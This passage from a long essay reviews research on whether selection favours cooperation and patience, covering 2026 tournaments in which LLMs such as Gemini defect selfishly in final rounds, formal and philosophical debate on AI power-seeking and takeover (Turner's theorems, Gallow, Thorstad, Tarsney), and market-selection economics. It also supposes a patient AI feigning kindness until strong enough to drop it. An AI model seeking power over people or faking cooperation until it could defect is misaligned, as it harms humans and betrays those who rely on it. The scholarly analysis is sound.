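When the chance of another round was above 0.5, both models mostly cooperated and neither lost population share. When it was below 0.5, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and took over two-thirds of the population, while the OpenAI model kept cooperating and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may have affected the exact numbers. But Gemini's behavior is what one would expect from a selfish agent that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so.

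The difference between reasoning and other models seems to matter less among newer models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models in *CoopEval*, and all of them, reasoning or not, consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. The researchers then changed the games so that cooperating could benefit a model. In some versions, the models met the same partners repeatedly or could see new partners' histories. In others, they could hand their decision to a mediator or sign contracts.

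Contracts and mediators worked best. Suppose two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, each player gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation that relied on repeated play was more fragile and dropped sharply when partners kept changing.

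Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection for individual payoff and found that it made cooperation more common in the games with these additions. This directly supports the view that competition rewards cooperation, as long as something already makes cooperation benefit the individual. The models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices, so the result does not show that selection favoured concern for others.

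When players know which round of a repeated game is the last, that round reveals more about their motives, because a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, many of them in games with ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Some of its opponents were programs that always defected, so some of its defections in that round were probably retaliation.

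Affonso suggested that the Claude models might value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledged that they might just not apply last-round reasoning. Affonso tested the study's most advanced models only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The study's reported total of 51,906 trials is also lower than the 54,560 reported for one of its two parts, so its exact figures need some caution.

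*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found similar differences. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against programs that used extortionate or generous strategies. The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortioners. In theory, at least in a long game, a player earns most against an extortioner by cooperating, but these models mostly refused. Such refusals make extortion less profitable and give generous players a further advantage.

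In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated when told that its partner was cooperative, but was less consistent when told the opposite. de Melo and colleagues also showed the models pictures of their partner's facial expressions. Friendly expressions had increased cooperation in an older generation of models, but had no overall effect on these three. If calculating agents respond to their partners' actions and not their expressions, the emotional signals in Frank's argument may lose much of their value.

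Some reasoning models seem to defect because they do not look far enough ahead. In *SODE* (2026), they often calculated the payoffs of only a single turn and defected even when this harmed them in the longer run. Encouraging them to think about the long term kept their cooperation with generous partners high. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could gossip publicly about one another, and they generally cooperated more when future rewards counted for more. This effect was strongest in reasoning models.

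Longer memory did not always help cooperation, although Millidge listed memory as a condition for it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 per cent when it could see eighty. Several other models cooperated almost all the time, however many rounds they could see. An agent with a long memory can hold on to grudges as well as trust, so the effect of memory probably depends on how readily the agent forgives.

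Together, these experiments support part of Millidge's last condition. Several models that can calculate when to defect do so in single-round games and in last rounds, but cooperate when many rounds remain or a contract protects them. The Claude models are exceptions, so the ability to calculate does not by itself remove a model's tendency to cooperate. But companies trained these models and could give them cooperative tendencies on purpose. The experiments cannot show whether such tendencies would last if the models competed for resources over many generations.

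### Partners and the powerless

Most of these results support kindness towards agents that can return a favour or punish a betrayal. They do not rule out the pessimist's claim that selection may still remove kindness towards those who can do neither. An agent could meet all of Millidge's conditions when dealing with its equals and still treat everyone else ruthlessly.

Gains from trade do not remove this problem. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but a strong agent may have a more profitable option. If trade with a weak neighbour would bring it 1 unit over ten years, and seizing the neighbour's land would bring it 5 units at once, a selfish agent would seize the land.

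Several commenters on Millidge's talk raised versions of this objection. One commenter could imagine a society of machines with trust, reputations and even something like affection, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans. This commenter compared such machines to corporations, which can keep agreements but do not matter for their own sake. Another pointed out that competition produced kindness among humans of similar power, and asked what humans have done to other species.

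Millidge's talk contains a partial answer. If enough AI systems have values that overlap with ours, they will have a strong reason to band together against one whose values do not. The powerless would then be safe because some powerful agents cared about them. This could work if enough such agents exist and keep their values, but it does not explain why competition would produce them.

A better reply builds on Frank's argument. A partner who is kind only when it benefits them may turn on you when betrayal benefits them more. Kindness to someone who can never return it is evidence of a concern that would last even then, which is why an employer might watch how an applicant treats the waiter. If an agent spends 1 unit a year on helping strangers, and its reputation for doing so attracts partners worth 2 units a year, selection will favour it over an agent that helps only its partners.

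This works only while others are watching and cannot easily check motives in some other way. A patient but selfish agent could help strangers while it needed the reputation, then stop once it was strong enough to do without partners. Better monitoring might expose such an agent, but it would also make kindness to strangers less useful as evidence. If AI systems can read one another's thoughts, as Millidge suggests, they can check directly for loyalty to partners and ignore how a partner treats anyone else. The mechanism Frank describes therefore protects the powerless most among agents that, like humans, can learn something but not everything about one another's motives.

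In a reply to the comments, someone who appears to be Millidge conceded much of the objection. He wrote that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but does not always. He added that cooperation might be a common outcome of competition, but that it might not include humans or lead to values we would consider good.

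## The case that rationality alone does not recommend seeking power

Christiano expected altruists to gather resources because agents with almost any long-term goal have reason to do so. Several philosophers doubt that this claim, called instrumental convergence, holds in a form that would support his argument. Power may be useful to nearly every agent, but for many the drawbacks of gaining it may outweigh the benefits.

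The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the claim about artificial agents in 2008. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro held that we should expect a superintelligent agent to want to survive, keep its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about what it ultimately wants. In 2012 Bostrom argued that certain achievements would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list resembles Omohundro's but includes better technology, and later writers added power.

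Gallow thinks this inference is bad. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the same step with a different example. He has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

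Two objections to seeking power apply to compassionate agents. Resources used to gain power do not help anyone in the meantime, and some ways of gaining power hurt the people the agent wants to help.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the convergence claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the odds of reaching it. A reward function assigns a reward to every state, and the agent collects it on each visit. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much discounted reward as possible.

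They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns from state s onward. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

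Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A machine that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. A machine that can choose which of two states to stay in can pick the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With *n* states, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). A second option therefore adds 0.17, while a tenth adds less than 0.01. Even on this definition, an agent that already has many options should not give up much to get another.

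The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most rearrangements of the same rewards among the states, with each rearrangement counted once. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in state A or state B. Any three different rewards, such as 3, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in two of the six and on A or B in the other four, so entering the room is optimal in most cases. If the agent had 99 places to settle besides shutdown, shutdown would be the best choice in only one arrangement in a hundred.

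Turner and colleagues proved that, given certain symmetries in the environment, the option that keeps more possibilities open never loses such a vote. They also proved that reversible steps hardly matter to a patient agent. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of those states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A choice matters mainly when it permanently closes off possibilities. For example, a foundation can't recover money it gives away, though it can reverse a move from shares to bonds.

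The paper's results apply only to agents that choose optimally in finite worlds whose state they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but said they did not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power takes power away from anyone else. They also described an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because a state's power is an average across reward functions, so a few with a lot to gain there can raise it even if most favor going elsewhere. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner had already softened an earlier claim because one of the links he had shown was "a bit tautological".

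Later work dropped the assumption of optimal choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) requires only that changing some setting of the decision-maker, such as its reward function, can lead it to pursue different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems, insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on, will tend to seek power for most settings of that function.

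### What a vote among goals leaves out

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the fear that artificial agents will take over. He objects partly because power-seeking comes in degrees. Most people want to be paid for their work, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and a tendency to avoid being switched off falls well short of that. An agent may also want to be in a good position to achieve its goals when those goals are to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

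He also doubts that counting options can predict behaviour. He replaces the single shutdown state in the example with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, the highest of a hundred different rewards falls in Dreamland in 98 per cent of rearrangements. By the theorem's logic, most agents should enter Dreamland, and designers could make dangerous machines harmless by telling them about it.

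A defender could answer that a sensible agent would value the 98 states similarly because they are so similar. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it gives up the method of counting states. If 98 kinds of sheep-counting amount to one option, we learn little from the number of states on each side of a choice until we know which differences the agent cares about.

A further objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If its rewards are 3 for shutdown, 1 for A and 0 for B, it will shut down. Swapping the 3 and the 1 gives a different agent. In a related footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements of rewards than others.

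The objection is strongest when the agent is deciding for itself. An outsider who knows nothing about a machine's goals may reasonably treat all arrangements as equally likely. But if an altruist knows that she wants to prevent blindness, the fact that most possible goals would favour keeping her money doesn't help her decide what to do. She needs to know whether keeping it would prevent more blindness. The average over many goals matters to her only if she is unsure what she will want later, which is the situation Christiano had in mind when he wrote about flexible influence.

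Thorstad thinks advanced systems may well have scruples. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act and nobody had asked it about the plan.

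### Agents with random desires

Gallow assumed that we know nothing about an agent's desires and asked what rationality alone would lead it to do. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, and randomly drew how strongly it desires each "world", a complete way things could turn out. The draws are independent, have the same average for every world, and are equally likely to fall above or below that average.

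In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If it can either take over a power station or water a plant, we should give each an even chance. Gallow found three slight biases that appear when Sia has more options or makes several choices in sequence.

One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to bring about a particular world, while two others are each an even gamble between two further worlds. If the strengths of Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, Sia will choose the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. A gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it is less often extremely good or bad. Gallow saw no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance.

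Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to further choices. If it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one, it will pass up the first unless that is its favourite, so it waits nine times out of ten. This bias can make Sia less likely to survive, even though it may look like a drive to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but leads to the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger.

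Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping its desires. In Gallow's simplest case, Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b* later, or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. It therefore compares the one world where it changes its desires with the better of the two where it keeps them, and it keeps them two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this bias, arguing that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because by then the goal is gone. If this is right, a patient altruist who loses interest in helping has made no mistake of instrumental reasoning, and she cannot rely on rationality alone to preserve her aims.

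Gallow's even odds depend heavily on treating each complete world separately. "Hunger ends after Sia takes power" and "hunger ends although Sia never took power" are different worlds, and how much Sia likes one has no bearing on how much it likes the other. Gallow does this to avoid assuming that an agent doesn't mind how it reaches its goal. A machine that loves calculating the digits of π, for example, might hate to interrupt its calculations to seize more computers. But someone who wants hunger to end usually wants it to end by whatever route, and so has some reason to acquire anything that makes that more likely. Resources are useful largely because desires have this structure, and Gallow's random desires lack it.

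His point about the drawbacks of seeking power still holds despite the criticism. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first will only keep you waiting. Similarly, a doctor at the scene of an accident would delay treatment by gathering resources first.

### When options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replied to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He agreed that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thought the idea had some truth and tried to identify how much.

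In his framework, an agent moves through a decision tree until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. At each branching, either the agent's choice or chance determines the next step. Different routes can lead to the same outcome, which gives goals the structure that Gallow's random desires lack. Any strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's power at a given point is the range of lotteries it could bring about from there.

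Tarsney assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and that a random process sets the utility of each outcome. The process must be symmetric (it favours no outcome over another), regular (every region of possible utilities has some chance), and almost certain not to make all outcomes equally good. He then defined three strengths of convergence. When the agent chooses between two positions, a kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses that one with probability 1.

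Four ways of comparing positions give different results.

| Comparison | Position X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's range, away from its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after outcomes swap labels | Strict |

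Suppose the possible outcomes are a malaria vaccine, a cholera vaccine and an opera house. From position Y, an agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. From position X, it can raise the chance to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. X gives more power by the interiority test, so every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose X. To move from Y to X, an agent that cares only about malaria would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with no vaccine at all.

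Gallow had complained that such results can follow from the definition of power. Gaining an ability without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, but this is also true of the ability to dance the Macarena, which nobody expects superintelligent machines to seek. Tarsney conceded that his results were elementary, but thought they mattered because they show that agents will sometimes accept losses and risks for more power, and because they cover some familiar cases. For example, a living agent can usually bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, simply by doing nothing, and it has many other options as well. Free information also never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it.

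However, real choices seldom pass these tests, because nearly every course of action closes off something that another would leave open. Tarsney proved that no ranking can settle all the cases the tests leave undecided. For example, with ten possible outcomes, it depends on the agent whether a "veto" or a "push" position is better. The veto position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The push position lets it raise one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the other nine at about 8 per cent each.

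| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the push |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Unless we know something about how the agent's utilities are spread, we cannot say which of the two positions it will probably choose, so neither is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour. Compassionate agents can differ in the same way, and two who both sought power might look for quite different things. One who mainly fears a few terrible futures will want a veto, while one who thinks that almost all futures fall far short of the best will want to be able to push for the best ones.

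The gaps matter much less for an agent that is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position is better than that, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as good. But the agent must still compare trying for such power with leaving things alone. Suppose success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. If it can expect 0.5 by leaving things alone, it should try only if its chance of success is above 50%, and if it can expect 0.9, that threshold rises to 90%.

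In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything like absolute power, seeking more power brings great risks and may rule out pleasures such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thought instrumental convergence might be of rather little help in predicting how agents would behave in such a world. He also left out preferences about actions themselves. If an agent might have an unlimited aversion to seeking power, no kind of power is absolutely convergent. He argued that when we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so the weaker forms of convergence may still hold. But this argument no longer applies if we know that the agent has side constraints.

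### An altruist's decision

Suppose an altruist can use her resources either to do 100 units of good now or to compete for control of a future that would be worth 2,000 units if she ran it. She has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If she loses or stays out, a rival takes control and produces a share *v* of those 2,000 units.

By staying out she can expect 100 + 2,000*v*. By competing she can expect 2,000 with a chance of 10 per cent and 2,000*v* with a chance of 90 per cent. Leaving the 100 aside, the gain from competing is therefore

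chance of winning × stake × (1 − v)

Against a rival who would waste everything, this comes to 0.1 × 2,000 × 1 = 200 units, so she should compete. Against a rival who would realise 90 per cent of the value, it comes to only 20 units, so she should help now, even though she is just as rational, patient and compassionate as in the first case.

The next table gives the chance of winning at which competing becomes as good as helping now.

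| Share of the value the rival would realise | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|
| −50% (the rival does harm) | 3.3% |
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 100% |

Whether patient altruists should compete for power therefore depends heavily on who they expect to win. The case for competing is strong if the winner would be a pure expander, which might realise nothing of value. If Christiano's estimate of a tenth for a future shaped by everyone's long-term preferences is right, the altruist would gain 180 units by competing even against ordinary people. She has little reason to seek power over others if she thinks most people's considered values would produce a future almost as good as her own values would.

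A large enough stake can outweigh every other consideration. An altruist who considers distant galaxies might put the stake at 2 trillion units instead of 2,000. She should then compete even against a rival who would realise 90 per cent of the value, if her chance of winning is better than one in 2 billion. But nobody can distinguish such a chance from zero, or from an equally small chance that her attempt would make things worse. This calculation supports seeking power most strongly for the altruists who look furthest ahead, whose estimates are the least reliable.

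The sum also leaves out what she would lose by fighting and the possibility that she will have changed by the time she wins, both of which make competing less attractive.

### Several agents at once

The altruist's chance of winning will not stay at 10 per cent if others respond to what she does. Turner and colleagues' definition treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends it to games with several players. A player's power is the best result the player could get while everyone else keeps their present strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. For example, a member of a project team has a lot of power if her colleagues will carry out whatever she asks, and very little if they will sabotage it.

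Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined power is at least that total. The two are equal only when every player is already playing a best response to the others. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 point if the coins match, and the other wins 1 point if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time, and the second could win every time by switching to tails. Each has a power of 1, so their combined power is 2, although there is only 1 point to win. If both choose at random, neither can average more than half a point, so their combined power falls to 1.

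As players get better at the game, power becomes scarcer because they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. One commenter found this rather obvious. Turner replied that he had expected the players' combined power to stay constant and had not believed the theorem at first. He added that the definition of power leaves out what a player gains by committing first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver can force the other to swerve by convincing her that he will tear off his steering wheel.

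The more agents' goals conflict, the more one agent's gain in power is another's loss. Stavrianos suspected that combined power is greatest when all players want the same thing. Tarsney gave the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. When people want different things and won't defer, an agent that seeks power must to some extent try to take it from others. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to Gallow's doubts, point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of their people.

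For an altruist, then, seeking power can be partly self-defeating. Suppose her chance of winning equals her share of the resources in the contest. If she puts in 100 and her rivals put in 900, her chance is 10 per cent, as in the original example. If her bid alarms the rivals into adding another 1,000, her chance drops to 5 per cent. Her gain against a wasteful rival then falls from 200 units to 100, which is the same amount of good she would do by helping now. Gallow mentions a milder form of this problem, in which having more options than others can cause resentment and competition.

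Other altruists also affect whether an altruist should seek power, because she loses little if one of them wins instead of her. Suppose ten altruists share the same values and have 100 units each. Their rivals put in 900 units whatever the altruists do, and would waste the 2,000 units at stake if they won.

| Altruists who compete | Their joint chance of winning | Expected value from the contest | Good done now by the rest | Total |
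|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 31% | 615 | 600 | 1,215 |
| 10 | 53% | 1,053 | 0 | 1,053 |

The best plan is for four of the ten altruists to compete and six to help. The fifth competitor would add slightly less than 100 units, and the tenth only about 53. If each altruist reasoned as though she were the only one, she would expect to gain 200 units by competing, so all ten would compete and do less good than if they had divided the work. An observer who saw only the six helpers might think they cared only about the short term, although they have the same values and patience as the four who compete.

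Dividing the work requires the six to trust that the four will still share their values if they win. If the six expect the winners to realise only half as much value as they would themselves, they have more reason to make their own bids.

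## Do patient agents gain influence, and with which values?

Christiano's claim that selection favours patience has a precedent in economics. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if families discounted the future at different rates, the most patient would end up owning all the capital, while the rest lived at subsistence level. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of this for households that earn wages but cannot borrow against them.

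The result depends on each household's discount factor, or how much it values next year's benefits relative to this year's. A household with a discount factor of 0.97 has reason to save when capital earns more than 1/0.97 − 1, or about 3.1 per cent a year. For a household with a factor of 0.96, the threshold is about 4.2 per cent. Capital earns less as it becomes more plentiful, so if both households save, the return eventually falls below 4.2 per cent. The less patient household then starts to spend its savings, while the other keeps saving. By the time the return has fallen to 3.1 per cent and the more patient household stops adding to its savings, the less patient one has only its wages.

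The most patient household does not always end up owning all the capital. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, gave a condition on technology under which it does, but also constructed an example in which it repeatedly runs out of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, added a stream of newcomers who start with nothing. In their model, less patient agents can hold some of the capital permanently, and a government can bring this about by issuing debt, taxing wages or subsidising capital.

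### Patience and accurate beliefs

Investors also have to predict which investments will pay. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among agents with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that when discount factors also differ, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, meaning whose consumption does not shrink to nothing. This holds if markets are complete, meaning traders can buy a claim on any possible event, such as a contract that pays only if next year's harvest fails.

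Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combined the two factors into a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error

To find the belief error, one divides each event's true probability by the probability the trader gives it, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by the true probabilities. A trader whose probabilities are all correct has an error of zero. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

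Suppose two traders have the same beliefs and log utility, which means that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. Such traders spend a fixed share of their wealth each period. A trader with a discount factor of 0.97 spends 3 per cent, and one with a factor of 0.96 spends 4 per cent. After *t* periods, the ratio of their consumption has changed by a factor of

(0.97 / 0.96)ᵗ

If the two traders consume equal amounts at the start, the more patient one consumes 2.8 times as much as the other after 100 periods and about 180 times as much after 500. The less patient trader's share of their joint consumption falls to 26 per cent and then to 0.6 per cent.

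This calculation is the same whether the money buys vaccines or yachts, so the theorem supports Christiano's view, at least when the two traders are equally well informed about the world.

Patience can also make up for some mistakes. Suppose the two traders bet on a fair coin each period. The less patient trader knows it is fair, while the more patient one overestimates the chance of heads. The table shows how their consumption would compare after 500 periods if heads came up exactly half the time.

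| Patient trader's estimate of heads | Consumption after 500 periods |
|---|---|
| 50% | Patient trader ahead by 178 to 1 |
| 55% | Patient trader ahead by 14 to 1 |
| 57.2% | About even |
| 60% | Patient trader behind by 152 to 1 |

A patient altruist who misjudges its investments badly enough will therefore lose to a less patient rival who understands them. If its mistakes are smaller, it will win anyway, and market prices will come to reflect its mistaken beliefs.

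Open-mindedness can be a disadvantage too. Blume and Easley compared equally patient traders who learn from experience by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If they all consider the truth possible from the start, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and gradually vanish. For a trader with two more unknowns, the gap grows roughly in proportion to time, or about tenfold between period 100 and period 1,000. A trader who rules out the truth from the start does far worse.

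### Where the theorems stop

When markets are incomplete, a mistaken trader can drive out an accurate one. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two equally patient traders can buy only one asset. One knows it will double their money each period, and the other wrongly believes it will triple their money. Given their preferences, the accurate trader saves 25 per cent of its wealth each period, while the optimist saves 37.5 per cent. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has only 1.7 per cent of the total after ten periods. It could win if it could bet against the optimist's forecast, but no such bet is available in this market.

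Optimists can also harm rational traders by raising prices. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that optimists may bid an asset up so far that rational traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This is the rational traders' best choice, but because of it they do not survive. Tarek Coury and a co-author found that in incomplete markets a range of beliefs survives regardless of the traders' discount factors, and that some of these beliefs never converge on the truth.

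This matters for anyone who saves for goals in the distant future, because hardly any market covers them. Nobody can buy a contract that pays out if a prophecy about the year 2500 fails. A movement that expects to rule the world by then may therefore save more than its better-informed rivals without ever losing money by betting on that belief.

Economic growth causes a different problem. The theorem about discount factors and beliefs assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. In a growing economy, it also matters how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a trader. If we call this η, with η = 1 for log utility, the index in Blume and Easley's simple example gains a term:

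survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error + (1 − η) × growth rate

Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and everyone's beliefs are accurate. A trader with a discount factor of 0.97 and an η of 2 has an index of about −0.050. A trader with a discount factor of 0.96 and an η of 1 has a higher index, about −0.041, so the less patient trader survives and the more patient one vanishes. The patient trader expects to be richer later, when extra consumption will mean little to it, so it spends more now.

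This could help altruists. A person's own wants may be nearly satisfied at some level of wealth, but someone who wants to help strangers can usually find another who needs help. With a discount factor of 0.96 and an η of 0.5, such an altruist has an index of about −0.031 and outlasts both other traders. But altruists have this advantage only over people whose wants are limited. A dynasty-builder who always wants more land may have an equally low η.

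Other work also finds limits to the theorem. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that markets eliminate poor forecasters if either total resources or traders' risk aversion is bounded, but not much more generally. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), attitudes to risk matter even with bounded resources if the economy consists of infinitely many tiny traders, because each trader's consumption can still grow without limit.

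The theorem assumes traders who would never gamble their last unit of consumption, but an altruist who values every additional life saved equally might. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it. Betting everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 each round, but an agent that always does this has only a one-in-27,000 chance of having anything left after twenty rounds. An agent that bets a fifth of its wealth each time follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. Its wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a round, and it never goes broke.

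Altruists who share the same values can't rely on a few lucky winners to make up for everyone else's losses indefinitely. Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident investors could thrive as a group even though each one's share of wealth would eventually fall. Blume and Easley replied that if the number of investors is fixed and each one's share vanishes, the group's share must vanish too. If 30,000 altruists each repeatedly bet everything on a separate coin that wins 60% of the time, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one will have money after twenty rounds, and each survivor will have about a million times its original stake. After forty rounds, the chance of any survivors is about one in 25,000. An altruist who wants influence in the distant future therefore has to be more cautious than the value it puts on each life would suggest.

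### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The best direct evidence that patient people become richer comes from Denmark. Epper, Fehr and colleagues asked about 3,600 middle-aged Danes to choose between earlier and later payments, with real money at stake, and matched their choices to official wealth records from 2001 to 2015 (*Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, 2020).

Throughout those fifteen years, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third among people of the same age. They were about 215,000 kroner (roughly $33,000) richer on average, which was half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted a person's rank as well as education did, and half as well as their parents' wealth did. When Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 other variables, including income, school grades and inheritance, about three-quarters of the association remained.

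Wealth might also make people patient, since people with savings have less need for money right away. Epper and colleagues therefore looked at 2,548 other Danes who had answered a cruder survey question about patience at ages 18 to 21. Their answers still predicted their wealth about thirty years later. This makes it less likely that wealth explains the whole pattern, but researchers can't assign patience at random, so some unmeasured trait may contribute to both patience and wealth.

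A difference of 6 or 7 percentiles is far from the outcome Ramsey imagined. Epper and colleagues found little relationship between patience and wealth among people who had trouble borrowing, probably because those who wanted to run down their wealth further could not. Most lives are also too short for a small difference in saving to compound much.

The researchers also measured altruism and found that, after controlling for other variables, its association with wealth rank among Danes was small and statistically insignificant. But a disadvantage too small to detect over one career could still matter over several centuries. The study also cannot show what patient people would do with power. Someone who waits for a larger payment may be saving for a new kitchen, so their patience tells us little about how much they care for people born in three hundred years.

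### Patient fanatics

If selection does favour concern for the distant future, it favours fanatics as well as altruists. Crawford uses "fanatics" for people, such as religious fundamentalists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists, who care strongly about the future but would shape it in ways Christiano would hate.

His model starts with a population of 1 per cent far-sighted altruists, 0.2 per cent fanatics and 98.8 per cent people who care only about the short term. The altruists' values spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics' at 1.8 and everyone else's at 1. Solving the replicator equation with these figures gives the following shares.

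| Time step | Altruists | Fanatics | Short-term majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | Almost 0% |

The altruists' share of the population grows as long as they spread their values faster than the average. It peaks at just over 20 per cent, shortly after step 8. By then there are so many fanatics that the average rate overtakes the altruists' rate, and the altruists' share starts to fall. By step 20 it is almost back to its starting level, although the altruists have grown faster than the original majority throughout.

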